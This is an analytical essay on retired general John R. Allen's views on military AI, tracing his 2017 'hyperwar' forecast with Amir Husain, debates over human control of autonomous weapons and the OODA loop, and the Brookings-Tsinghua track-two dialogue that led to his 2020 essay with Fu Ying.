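# John R. Allen on AI in war, from hyperwar to risk-reduction talks with China

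## John Allen, automated decisions in war and unofficial diplomacy

John R. Allen is a retired four-star general of the US Marine Corps who has spent much of the past decade writing and speaking about artificial intelligence in war. Two parts of that work seem to conflict. In 2017 Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain described "hyperwar", fighting so automated that people have almost no part in its decisions. In 2019 Allen was helping to lead unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on the dangers of military AI, and in December 2020 he argued in print that the two countries could avoid a runaway arms race. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been describing different parts of a single view. Judging which is more likely requires some knowledge of Allen and of a few ideas from military theory and diplomacy.

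### Allen's career and commercial ties

Allen commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan from July 2011 to February 2013 and was the first Marine to command a theater of war, according to his official biography, GLOBSEC US Foundation's *General John R. Allen*. He then served as President Barack Obama's envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State, which grew to 65 members. From November 2017 to June 2022 he was president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He now directs the GeoTech Center at the GLOBSEC US Foundation, a security policy organization, and advises Microsoft. He had already worked on diplomacy in Asia before 2019. As a general he spent nearly three years directing Asia-Pacific policy in the office of the secretary of defense, and he also took part in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear program.

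Allen resigned from Brookings in June 2022 during a federal inquiry into alleged illegal lobbying for Qatar, which he denied. The Justice Department closed the inquiry in January 2023 without charges, according to his lawyer, quoted in *Feds drop lobbying probe of retired general, lawyer says* (Suderman and Mustian, 2023).

Allen's business connection with Husain predates their writing on hyperwar. Husain founded SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas, and ran it until the end of 2023. SparkCognition (2016) announced in a press release on June 21, 2016, that Allen had joined its board. The firm then sold cybersecurity and industrial software, and Allen's remarks in the release were about cyber threats to infrastructure and did not mention weapons. The company later formed a subsidiary to sell AI to government and defense agencies, including technology for autonomous systems. GovConWire's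 *SparkCognition Launches Government-Focused AI Subsidiary With DoD Vets as Board Members* lists both Allen and Husain among the subsidiary's directors. SparkCognition has since become Avathon. An undated company profile, Avathon's *General John R. Allen (Ret)*, still lists him as a board member, and his GLOBSEC biography credits him with a share in five AI patents.

A director of a company that sells AI to the military has a stake in the military buying it. That is a good reason to check Allen's forecasts against other evidence, though it does not make them wrong. It is a poor explanation for any difference between his 2017 and 2020 writing, because he already had the tie to the company before the 2017 piece and seems to have kept it long after the 2020 one.

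### The OODA loop and human oversight

The OODA loop, devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, is a model of how a fighting force responds to events in four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. When a warship is under attack, its radar detects an object, the crew or their software identifies it as an incoming missile, someone decides to shoot, and the ship launches an interceptor. The loop then starts again with the radar. The side with the faster loop has the advantage because it acts on the current situation while the enemy is still responding to an earlier one.

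Automation shortens some steps of the loop more than others. Suppose that observing, orienting, deciding and acting each take ten seconds when people do the work. If machines cut the other three steps to one second each and a person still makes the decision, the loop falls from 40 seconds to 13, and the decision's share of it rises from a quarter to about three quarters. NSI's *Speaker Session Summary* (2021), a record of a talk that Allen and Husain gave to a Pentagon audience, describes the time for the entire loop falling "to near zero" in a hyperwar. A loop that waits for a person cannot take near zero time, so the phrase leaves little room for case-by-case human approval.

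Human oversight comes in degrees, however. Military writers usually distinguish three:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves that particular attack.
- With a human *on* the loop, the system selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With the human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running, although people chose beforehand where to use it, for how long and against what kinds of target.

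These labels describe the formal arrangement, which can differ a good deal from the real one, because control depends at least as much on time and information as on a person's formal role. A supervisor who has two seconds to press a stop button has very little control. So does an operator who is officially in the loop but approves a hundred recommendations an hour with no means of checking any of them.

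A state can also allow different degrees of automation for different decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing treats that agreement as a foundation for further steps, but thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. These positions are consistent, because a person can keep the decision to launch while software does much of the observing and orienting behind it. Even Husain and Allen, in an essay on the coming style of warfare, predicted that human decision-making would be minimized in "the vast majority" of the processes of war, not all of them.

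### The security dilemma

If faster decisions win battles, each side has a reason to take people out of the decision loop, and a stronger one if it suspects the other of doing so. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a war. The problem is harder with software than with missiles or ships, which a rival can count by satellite. Whether a weapon waits for human approval may depend on a setting that outsiders cannot see and its owner can change overnight.

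An invented example with two states shows the logic precisely. Each state either keeps human approval or automates, without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers mean better outcomes, and the two versions differ only in what a state gains by automating alone.

| Outcome | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep human approval | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one automates | 4 for the automator, 0 for the other | 2 for the automator, 0 for the other |
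| Both automate | 1 each | 1 each |

In Version 1, if the rival keeps human approval, a state gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If the rival automates, the state gets 1 by automating and 0 by holding back. A state therefore does better by automating whatever the rival does, so both automate and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance alone does not help, because a state that fully believed its rival's promise of restraint would still do better by breaking its own.

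In Version 2, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival keeps human approval, the state earns 3 by keeping it too and 2 by automating. If the rival automates, the state still does better by automating, which earns 1 instead of 0. Two outcomes are therefore stable if each state expects them: both keep human approval, or both automate. This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which talks can try to change what each state expects of the other.

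Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to its rival's restraint. In Version 2, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and automating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. In Version 1, automating is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always 1 more than holding back. More generally, if automating alone is worth *T*, holding back is better only when *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *T*). At *T* = 2.5, the state must be more than two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint, and if *T* is 3 or more, no degree of confidence is enough.

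Much of the argument over military AI is in effect about the size of *T*. People who think speed decides wars will put it high, while those who expect automated weapons to misfire or start fights that nobody ordered will put it low, because a state that automates alone also has to live with those accidents. Diplomats can try to lower *T* through inspections or penalties for cheating. Real states also deal with each other repeatedly, so fear of how a rival will respond later can sustain restraint even where a single round would not.

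The example leaves out the danger that a government may mistake a technical failure for an attack, which gives states a reason to talk in either version. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that distrustful governments may have too little time and information to tell the two apart, and may retaliate for an accident. Xiao proposes starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. This is a confidence-building measure, a limited step meant to lower the risk of misreading a rival. Because neither side has to give up a weapon, it is possible even between states that both intend to automate.

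### How track-two talks differ from government talks

Track-one diplomacy is official negotiation between people who represent their governments and can commit them. Track-two dialogues bring together experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 meetings are also unofficial, but some serving officials attend. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives similar definitions. Allen's talks with the Chinese were track two. As a retired general and think-tank president, he could tell his counterparts how American officers think about automated weapons, but he could not promise that the United States would keep a human in the loop.

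Unofficial talks can be useful because their participants lack authority. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, explained why on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Participants explore ideas, not policies, and governments keep "total deniability" about the results, so they can adopt or reject a proposal freely. Officials also seldom have time for what Edelman called "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies. The hope is that track two has better ideas than official channels, though he did not claim that it has better access. Edelman is describing his own project, and he does not mention a drawback of deniability. If a government later adopts an idea, outsiders can rarely show that it came from the talks.

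Official talks have authority, but they can fail for lack of preparation. The first intergovernmental meeting on AI was in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, Edelman's colleague in the dialogue and the host of the podcast, called it "shambolic" and said that the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Sun called the same meeting a "cautious but meaningful step", and both descriptions may be right. Unofficial experts can work out in advance what the other side means by its terms and what it wants to discuss.

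Such talks also carry risks, and Guest and Williams focus on two. Participants may pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more capable systems, since some safety techniques also make AI more useful. They may also reveal how advanced their own country is, by accident or on purpose to build trust. A rival that is more certain of a country's strength may act more boldly. Guest and Williams add that some American policymakers complain that Washington has to make concessions just to get a dialogue. They conclude that plenty of useful topics, including regulation, risk assessment before release and shared red lines, avoid the two main risks.

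Track-two talks can therefore give states in the position of Version 2 some of the knowledge that might justify expecting restraint, but they cannot commit anyone to it. The talks have no effect unless decision-makers hear what was learned and believe it.

### A timeline and a test

- 2017: Allen and Husain published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, and C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) covered it in August. Allen became president of Brookings in November.
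- 2019: Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began their track-two dialogue in October.
- 2020: Allen and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, published their essay on reducing the risks of AI in December.
- 2021: Allen and Husain spoke about hyperwar to a Pentagon audience on December 16.
- 2022: Allen left Brookings in June.
- 2026: In May the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By June the track-two dialogue had run to 14 rounds. In September the governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a further round of official talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On November 11 The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen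 that would share testing methods.

The order of these dates does not by itself show that Allen changed his mind about automated war before he turned to diplomacy. A change of mind means withdrawing or contradicting an earlier statement, whereas a change of emphasis gives more weight to another part of a person's view and leaves the earlier statements standing. Someone can forecast that war will become automated without recommending it, and may want rivals to talk because of that forecast.

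Allen changed his mind if any of his later statements is incompatible with an earlier one. If he first held that states would automate whatever their rivals did, and later that mutual restraint was within reach, he moved from something like Version 1 to something like Version 2. If he held all along that automation was likely without an agreement and dangerous with or without one, he had no earlier view to retract. Silence about an earlier view is weak evidence either way, because people often stop repeating views they still hold. A return to the old view after he had stated the new one would be much stronger evidence that he held both together. Allen also wrote the main texts with other people, Husain in one case and Fu in the other, so each is evidence of what he was willing to sign, which may differ from what he would have written alone.

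## The hyperwar argument of 2017 and 2018

In "On Hyperwar", published in July 2017, Allen and Husain used a series of imagined scenes to present AI as the next fundamental change in warfare. C4ISRNET reported that their examples of earlier changes were cavalry, the rifled musket and the Blitzkrieg. The next year, SparkCognition's own press published the text in Husain's *Hyperwar*, a collection of essays by several experts.

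### What the word means

Force India, an Indian defense magazine, printed an extract from the book. The extract, *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, defines hyperwar as conflict in which people make almost none of the decisions in the OODA loop, so that a force responds almost the instant it observes something. During the Second World War, the word had referred to a war with many theaters around the globe. Allen and Husain intended "hyper" in its Greek sense of over or above, and they considered the speed of decisions and the number of actions a force could take at the same time unprecedented.

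In hyperwar, people would still give "broad, high-level inputs", while machines would plan, carry out the plan, adapt it and make thousands of individual decisions without further human input. For instance, a commander might order a force to keep enemy ships in port and leave the choice of drones, routes and targets to software.

The two men described hyperwar more loosely than in 2017 in their second *Proceedings* article, "AI Will Change the Balance of Power", which the U.S. Naval Institute published in August 2018. They attributed hyperwar to the speed of AI-powered intelligence analysis and decision support, and allowed that a person might still be involved in the decision. The difference matters for any test of the forecast, because a war in which officers really decide on every strike could be hyperwar under the 2018 description but not under the 2017 definition, however fast software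 finds the targets.

### Four claimed advantages

The first advantage is that software, unlike a trained officer, can be copied. People decide slowly, lose concentration and need rest. A program that makes decisions can run on thousands of cheap computers at once. Husain and Allen think this would give a military an essentially infinite supply of tactical, operational and strategic decisions. A force with 10,000 drones would not need 10,000 pilots. But copies also share their faults, so an enemy who learns to deceive one drone may be able to deceive them all.

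The second is coordination. An army can beat a larger enemy if it is stronger where and when they fight. Suppose 300 drones defend ten sites, 30 at each, and an attacker has 100. If all 100 attack one site together, they outnumber its defenders by more than three to one. If they scatter before help comes, they can do the same at the next site. Human staffs find this hard because they have to work out where the enemy is weak, how quickly it can reinforce, who should fire at what and how to avoid return fire. Husain and Allen expect machines to instantly work all of this out and direct a large group of sensors and weapons.

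The third is logistics. Human armies need food, clothing and protection, and wounded soldiers need medical teams, evacuation and field hospitals. Autonomous drones would mainly need energy and ammunition, and commanders could write off any that were lost, so a larger share of the force could fight instead of supplying the fighters. Most drones at the time had remote pilots, which limited this benefit. The radio link introduced a delay that ruled out fast air combat, the enemy could jam it, and the pilots suffered combat stress even at a distance. Husain and Allen proposed putting the decision-making on board. They say less about who would repair, charge and replace the drones. That work would move some of the burden from the front to workshops and factories without removing it.

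C4ISRNET gives the fourth as "instant mission adaptations". A human unit whose plan fails may have to report back and wait for new orders. The drones in the book extract belong to a swarm, a group whose members adjust to one another, so when the enemy destroys one, the others can take over its task. This helps most where communications are poor, because the swarm does not have to consult a distant headquarters.

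All four are advantages over an opponent who lacks them. If the defender in the example can also gather its drones in seconds, the attacker may meet 300 of them at the first site. The description of future war therefore becomes an argument for competing, because being the only side without the technology would be disastrous, even though having it may bring no lasting lead.

### The case for competing

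Allen put his name to that argument in November 2017, in a report on the future of NATO. He led the project for GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, and the British strategist Julian Lindley-French was the lead writer. Lindley-French, Brzezinski and colleagues (2017), in *One Alliance*, expected the cycle of decision and action to shrink from days and hours to minutes and seconds, or even less. They suggested that this might be the most revolutionary change in conflict since the atomic bomb, and warned that NATO risked "rapid relative decline" if it did not exploit the new technology. They proposed a NATO center for the study of hyperwar and a research agency modeled on DARPA, which develops new technology for the Pentagon. They used the term "hyperwar" inconsistently. In one passage it means a war so advanced and destructive that its effects would be worse than those of the Second World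 War, which concerns the damage rather than who makes the decisions.

A companion paper, *Future War NATO* (Lindley-French, 2017), made the same case through fiction. Lindley-French wrote it with Allen and two other retired commanders. It describes two versions of a naval battle between NATO and Russia in 2025. In one, the NATO task force loses because the allies failed to invest in AI, quantum computing and drone swarms. In the other, it defends itself successfully because they did invest. The scenarios explain what the four men believed but are not evidence for it, since the men chose both endings.

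Allen made his clearest statement about China the following spring, in a general survey of AI written with his Brookings colleague Darrell West. In *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, West and Allen (2018) argued that the side that decides fastest and acts soonest "will generally prevail". They wrote that Americans were still debating whether to use autonomous lethal weapons at all, while the Chinese and Russians were "not nearly so mired in this debate", so the United States should expect to have to defend itself against such weapons. They argued that where the West placed humans in the loop would determine whether it could compete, and concluded that preparing for hyperwar must become a high priority.

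West and Allen's evidence about Chinese resources is weaker than their conclusion. In one place they describe a Chinese goal of investing $150 billion in AI by 2030, and in another a plan to build a domestic industry worth almost that much. An industry's value is different from what the government spends on it, and even more so from what the army spends on weapons. They connect civilian AI to the military by arguing that much AI research is dual-use, meaning that engineers can quickly adapt civilian work for security purposes. That is reasonable, but it shows only what China could do, not what it had decided to do. Lindley-French and colleagues had gone further and stated that China's planned spending on AI far exceeded everyone else's, including that of the United States.

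"AI Will Change the Balance of Power" turned from the speed of war to who would gain power. Allen and Husain argued that the larger army has usually had the advantage in conventional war, so analysts could estimate a country's potential by counting the people fit to serve. Autonomous systems weaken that rule because money and software can replace soldiers. Small, rich countries would gain, and Allen and Husain cited Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as states that already had influence out of proportion to their size. Countries with large stocks of old equipment would also gain. China had been converting fighter jets designed in the 1950s and 1960s into drones, though Allen and Husain admitted that nobody outside China knew how it planned to use them. Insurgents could buy commercial parts. Thirteen drones had recently attacked a Russian air base in Syria, and Russian defenses defeated them,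 but Allen and Husain asked what would have happened in a larger attack under more sophisticated AI control.

They made the fairly modest recommendation that the United States stay nimble and invest more in learning, research and development. They did not propose removing people from decisions to kill, but they wrote that the benefits of a tighter OODA loop "cannot be overlooked or ignored" and that autonomy was coming to weapons regardless of the worries about it. In terms of the two-state example, they thought a state would gain a great deal by automating alone. The article does not discuss whether a rival might hold back if the United States did.

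Husain used stronger language when he spoke for himself. In his August 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, he said, "We must be the best in AI research", and he said the same about using AI systems. He pointed to China's published aim of leading the field by 2030 and predicted that dominance in AI would bring dominance on the battlefield. He also thought the United States would lose some of the advantage it gained from expensive training, because a poorer enemy could train an algorithm in simulation and field skilled "pilots" that never tire. The call for American supremacy in AI is Husain's, since Allen did not take part in the interview, though he may have agreed with all of it.

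### Limits and early support for talks

Both men, in separate statements, accepted limits on automation. Husain told C4ISRNET that victory would depend on the right balance between people and machines. Giving up too much human control too soon would compromise "transparency and safety", while keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy. He expected that a person might still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, especially in peacetime and minor conflicts. He also said that people would still decide whether to start a war and that autonomous weapons would have to obey the laws of armed conflict.

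In Allen's defense, the NATO report states that humans must remain at the center of decision-making and calls for virtual barriers within AI systems. His paper with West recommends keeping human oversight and control. These commitments are hard to reconcile with a war in which people are almost absent from the decision loop, unless officers control the planning but not each attack. Neither document explains whether that would be enough.

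Allen and Husain also saw that autonomous weapons could make war more likely. Greater precision and a willingness to lose machines should reduce civilian deaths, but leaders may find a war easier to justify when few of their own soldiers will die in it. Such wars might escalate. They left open whether this would happen, but said the United States had to prepare for it.

In the NATO report, Lindley-French and colleagues also urged the alliance to seek new arms control talks with Russia while strengthening its forces, and to set up consultative councils with China, India and other Asian states. Allen himself told a reporter that NATO would benefit from a council with China like the one it had with Russia (Herszenhorn, 2017, *Panel urges NATO to step up dialogue with China*). The proposed talks with Russia were about missiles, nuclear weapons and troops near the borders, and Allen's stated reason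 for the council was the extent of China's influence. None of the proposals concerned AI weapons. Still, Allen was recommending military competition and dialogue with rivals in the same month, almost two years before the Brookings-Tsinghua talks began.

### How military writers received the idea

The term spread quickly. MeriTalk (2018) reported that speakers at a military technology conference in San Diego that year agreed the next world war could be a hyperwar, though its article mistook the GLOBSEC study for NATO's own. A 2019 essay from the U.S. Naval Institute described a fictional "Secretary of Hyperwar" who runs the Pentagon from an armored bus. In July 2019 a journal of Taiwan's defense ministry printed a Chinese translation of Allen and Husain's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, in a journal of the Marine Corps University,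 treats hyperwar as a common description of future warfare. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, quotes the 2017 definition and asks where people would fit in. These examples are good evidence of the idea's influence, but they give little support to the forecast itself because most of these writers adopted the idea without testing it.

The defense analyst Paul Scharre accepts much of the mechanism but is more worried about its consequences. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he explains that armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies because a commander can manage only about three to five units directly. Software has no such limit and could direct thousands of separate drones. Militaries might therefore gradually give up control, first over how units move and eventually over the course of the war. People might still choose to start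 a war but be unable to control its escalation or end it when they wished. Scharre thinks this is unlikely in the near or medium term and would probably take decades.

Scharre also quotes Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college, who foresaw a "singularity" at which combat becomes too fast for the human brain and people must hand most decisions to machines. Allen and Husain's forecast is very similar. When officers on both sides expect this, each side can cite the other's writing as a reason to prepare.

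A different objection is that machines are bad at the most important part of the loop. James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, goes back to John Boyd, who put most weight on orientation, the step at which people make sense of what they observe. Orientation draws on experience, culture and new information, and it affects all the other steps, including what a person notices, so a force that misunderstands its situation gains nothing by acting faster. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, but in war the data are often scarce or deliberately falsified, and an enemy will try to change the rules. Nuclear war is the extreme case, because a system could learn about it only from simulations.

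Johnson does not think armies can solve the problem by limiting AI to minor tactical decisions, because a small unit's mistake can have strategic consequences. A human supervisor is not a complete safeguard either, because people are more likely to defer to a machine when they are stressed and short of time, as they would be in hyperwar. Johnson also cites Boyd's view that the fast rhythm of small units has to fit within the slower rhythm of the levels above them. If Boyd is right, a military could not shorten its whole decision loop to almost no time without losing coherence.

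Allen and Husain could reply that they left the broad aims to people, and that in some fights, such as a missile attack on a ship, a rough judgment made in time is better than a good one made late. They could add that they were predicting what militaries would do, and that states may automate unwisely if they fear falling behind. Johnson also expects that pressure to drive armies toward AI. His objection would then be a reason to think hyperwar more dangerous, but not less likely. The reply works for missile defense and drone combat, where the situation is narrow and the aim is clear. It does not justify the claim that software can supply unlimited *strategic* decisions, because orientation matters most in strategy, and past data help least there.

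### The forecast in 2026

Husain believes events have proved the forecast right. In *Hyperwar Ascendant*, a later, undated essay reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he writes that militaries around the world now seem to accept hyperwar as a fact and that the OODA loop is collapsing. Whether he is right depends on which of the two descriptions he means.

The 2026 war with Iran fits the looser definition, because AI helped to select targets there. That use of AI does not by itself meet the 2017 definition. Governments still decided to go to war, as Husain had said they would, and software that proposes targets can leave the decision to strike with an officer. How much the officer really decides depends on the workload. If 20 officers on 12-hour shifts review every target the software suggests, each has 48 minutes per target at 300 targets a day, but less than five minutes at 3,000. The officers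 are formally in the loop in both cases, so a war could come close to the 2017 definition without anyone ordering their removal, and the total number of strikes would not show that this had happened.

The military strategist John Arquilla argues that air power failed in Iran even with the help of AI. If he is right, the war is stronger evidence against West and Allen's claim that the faster side generally prevails than against the prediction that fighting will become automated. AI can help an air force find and hit targets sooner, but that does not win a war if the enemy refuses to give in after losing them.

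## The Brookings–Tsinghua talks and Allen's 2020 essay

In their 2018 paper, West and Allen described China as much less troubled than the United States about autonomous weapons. About eighteen months later, Allen was helping to lead talks with Chinese experts on how to limit these weapons.

### How the talks began

The initiative was not Allen's alone. Before the talks started, two Brookings scholars, Hass and Balin, had criticized the habit of treating AI as a contest in which every Chinese advance is an American loss. They thought this gave both countries less reason to work on shared problems or learn from each other. They also took the military danger seriously. They compared the coming change in war to the same three precedents Allen and Husain had used in their hyperwar forecast, and wrote that both countries were investing heavily in machine decisions with minimal human involvement.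 But they drew a different conclusion, that both sides had a reason to set boundaries because fighting at machine speed could escalate before anyone intended it. They suggested drawing lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

*How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (Brookings Institution, 2025) records a public event at which participants recalled how the dialogue began. In July 2019 Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at an international forum. Afterwards, Xiao Qian said, Brookings asked Fu Ying, who chaired the center, whether the two institutions could start a US-China dialogue on AI and national security. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, said the organizers feared that two rivals building up military AI without talking about it could stumble into a war neither wanted. They also believed that nuclear nonproliferation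 rules had begun between the two superpowers and later reached other countries, and they hoped to repeat that pattern.

Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, name Brookings, CISS, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as the organizers. The last two seem to have been mainly sponsors, since CISS (2020) called the work a joint project of Brookings and CISS, supported by the other two. The first session was in Beijing in October 2019. The second was in Munich on February 14, 2020, where Fu and Allen led the two teams and some of the Chinese scholars joined by video, according to CISS's *The Second Session of "China-US AI Security Dialogue" Held in Munich* (2020). The pandemic forced the third session online in late October. After that meeting, CISS (2020) reported that working groups had prepared material between sessions and exchanged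 their findings.

The participants agreed to keep their discussions and findings confidential until December 2020. CISS announced the Munich session the day after it took place, so the talks themselves were not secret. Meserole thought that privacy took pressure off the participants, and that dinners and side conversations gave them personal ties that lasted after the talks moved online. Because of the confidentiality, outsiders cannot tell which side made which concessions. The main public record of these three sessions is what their two leaders chose to write.

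Meserole put particular weight on memos in which each team explained how it thought AI systems fail. He believed they helped answer a specific argument for haste. If American planners believe the Chinese do not understand these failures, they will expect China to deploy weapons without safeguards, and may skip their own safeguards to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way. A competent memo from the other side weakens this argument. In the two-state example, it raises *p*, the probability a state assigns to its rival's restraint. If it also describes failures the reader had overlooked, it lowers *T*, the value of automating alone. However, Meserole did not name a weapons program that slowed down because of the memos.

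### What the two teams discussed and agreed

Allen's essay lists four subjects:

- Off-limits targets: whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, and whether some areas should be free of them altogether.
- Proportionality and human oversight: how these could prevent escalation that nobody intended.
- Off-limits data: what data militaries may use to train weapons, and whether states should promise not to corrupt each other's training data.
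- Norm-building: what part the two countries should play in developing international rules and reducing risks.

A promise not to corrupt data would be unusual, since armies normally regard an enemy's weapons as legitimate targets for sabotage. The argument for it is that a weapon trained on corrupted data may mistake civilian targets for military ones and could kill civilians on the saboteur's own side.

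Machine-learning systems often fail in ways that people do not expect or understand, so both teams wanted more testing and more research into explainable AI. They also feared that the speed of these systems could make a conflict escalate rapidly, that the weapons would spread to non-state groups, and that civilians would die when a system chose the wrong target or an attacker exploited it.

Both teams affirmed three points. First, AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, and their developers and operators should have training and bear responsibility for this. Second, the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", particularly because of their technical limitations. Third, the dialogue should continue. The third point required no concessions from either side, and the first mostly restated existing law, although holding developers responsible would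 go further than many armies might like.

The second point matters most for automated war, but the word "appropriate" leaves it almost meaningless. A government could call any degree of oversight appropriate, from approving every attack to choosing an area and target type the day before. In *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, Gardels described the shared aim as keeping human commanders "always in the loop", which is much stronger than the aim Allen reported. Gardels edits *Noema*, the magazine that published the essays, and co-founded the Berggruen Institute.

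Fu and Allen also seem to mean different things by "proportionality." Fu applies it to self-defense, where the scale of a state's response must match the seriousness of the attack. Allen pairs it with distinction, the duty to tell soldiers from civilians, which suggests he means the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A state that answered one missile with one missile could meet Fu's standard but break this rule if its missile hit a crowded market.

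Even basic terms were unsettled. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined US-China track-two talks on AI around 2020. He told Vincent (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that the two sides had been "talking past each other" because they defined lethal autonomous weapons differently, and that they grasped the difference only after writing their definitions down. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published their first parallel definitions only in August 2024, in the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and its Chinese counterpart.

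The Chinese team proposed being more exact by grading weapons' autonomy on a scale, for example with five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The names resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars. Negotiators could then require a particular kind of human control at each level instead of arguing about autonomous weapons in general. Fu does not say what would place a weapon at a given level, and many weapons would not stay at one. A ship's defenses might fire by themselves at missiles but wait for an officer's approval before firing at aircraft. Allen's essay does not mention the scale. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, later described such a classification as a direction to explore, so the experts had apparently not settled the matter.

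### Two essays with different starting points

Fu and Allen published separate essays under one title on December 17, 2020. Allen begins by noting that the U.S. and Chinese governments had no sustained dialogue on AI and national security. As relations worsened, he writes, a latent security dilemma intensified because each country watched the other's weapons and tried to work out what they meant. Talk of a new arms race would add to the strain. But "a runaway arms race is not inevitable", he writes, and the two countries did not have to repeat the nuclear build-up of the Cold War.

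Allen mainly argued that the United States and China should agree on norms, confidence-building measures and boundaries early, while most AI-enabled weapons were still immature and few were in wide use. He expected armed forces to be less willing to give up such weapons once they had paid for them and built their plans around them. He used cybersecurity as a warning, because serious debate about it began only after countries had built a global network and attackers had learned to exploit it.

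The argument about cost is sound, but waiting also has an advantage that Allen does not discuss. Before a weapon exists in large numbers, governments know little about what they would be giving up, how it fails or how an inspector could detect cheating. The history of chemical weapons, which Hass and Balin cite as a model and Allen had mentioned that August, supports waiting. States banned their use after the First World War had shown what they did, and agreed to destroy their stocks only decades later. An early agreement may be easier to sign because it is vague, and a vague agreement would suit the confidence-building measures on Allen's list better than the boundaries.

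Some experts want a complete ban on weapons that can find and kill people on their own. Fu thought that a global consensus on a ban would be hard to reach and that any negotiations would take a long time, while the technology was developing so fast that its military use was "all but inevitable". She argued that it would be more practical to make the weapons comply with existing international law. Zheng reports in *China-US relations* that Fu repeated the point at a Tsinghua forum the next day, where she also proposed an inclusive international committee to develop norms.

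Fu gives three reasons for restraint. AI may be unable to confine an attack to military targets. Training data that is biased, or that another country has contaminated, may produce false intelligence and lead commanders to deploy forces by mistake. And people and machines work together badly, because software lacks intuition, common sense and a sense of responsibility. She therefore wanted countries to prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Read literally, that could rule out nearly all the software that advises commanders, since no program in 2020 understood responsibility. She does not say whether she meant this or only that such software must estimate risks and leave the decision to an officer, which would be far easier to accept.

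Fu also stays closer to her government than Allen does to his. She cites proposals by Xi Jinping and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, as signals of cooperation, and she writes that China "is ready to work with the U.S.," while Allen makes no such promise for Washington.

### The essay and the hyperwar argument compared

| Point | Allen's co-written work, 2017–2018 | Allen's essay, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
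| Machine speed | The faster side generally wins | Fast systems could make a conflict escalate |
| Machine decisions | Software does not tire and adapts at once | Software often fails in unexpected ways |
| People | Almost absent from the decision loop | Should have "appropriate" oversight or control |
| China | Less hesitant about autonomous weapons | Its experts mostly share American experts' concerns |
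| Advice to the United States | Prepare for hyperwar and invest in AI | Negotiate norms before the weapons are widespread |

Both arguments start from machine speed, which is an advantage to seize in the earlier work and a cause of escalation in the essay. These claims are compatible, because a system that lets a navy fire first also gives its officers less time to discover that the "attack" on their screens was a fault. The entries on people are compatible too, since the first is a forecast and the second is a recommendation. On China, West and Allen were writing about a country, while the essay reports the opinions of experts, who may have little influence on what their army buys.

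The advice is harder to reconcile. If the United States spends heavily to have the fastest weapons, China will see the threat that Allen's essay is meant to reduce. Allen could answer that a country can arm and negotiate at the same time, as Washington did with Moscow, and he does not ask the United States in the essay to stop developing anything. But he does not say there how much speed Americans should be willing to give up for an agreement, or what would happen to an army that kept human oversight and fought one that did not, which was the central problem of the hyperwar writing.

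The 2020 essay does not use the word "hyperwar" or retract the forecast. Its most quoted claim is only that a runaway arms race is not inevitable. This is compatible with what Allen and Husain wrote in 2018, that autonomy was coming to weapons regardless of the worries about it. Two countries could avoid such a race by agreeing on tests, hotlines and forbidden targets, and still end up with forces that rely mostly on machines to fight.

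### "Turning Point" and the summer of 2020

Allen's other work that year shows that he had not dropped the idea of hyperwar. His book *Turning Point* (West and Allen, 2020) came out on July 28, between the Munich session and the online one. It covers health care, education, transport and defense, and the recommendations the publisher lists are mostly about domestic regulation, such as audits for bias, stronger privacy rules and clearer corporate liability.

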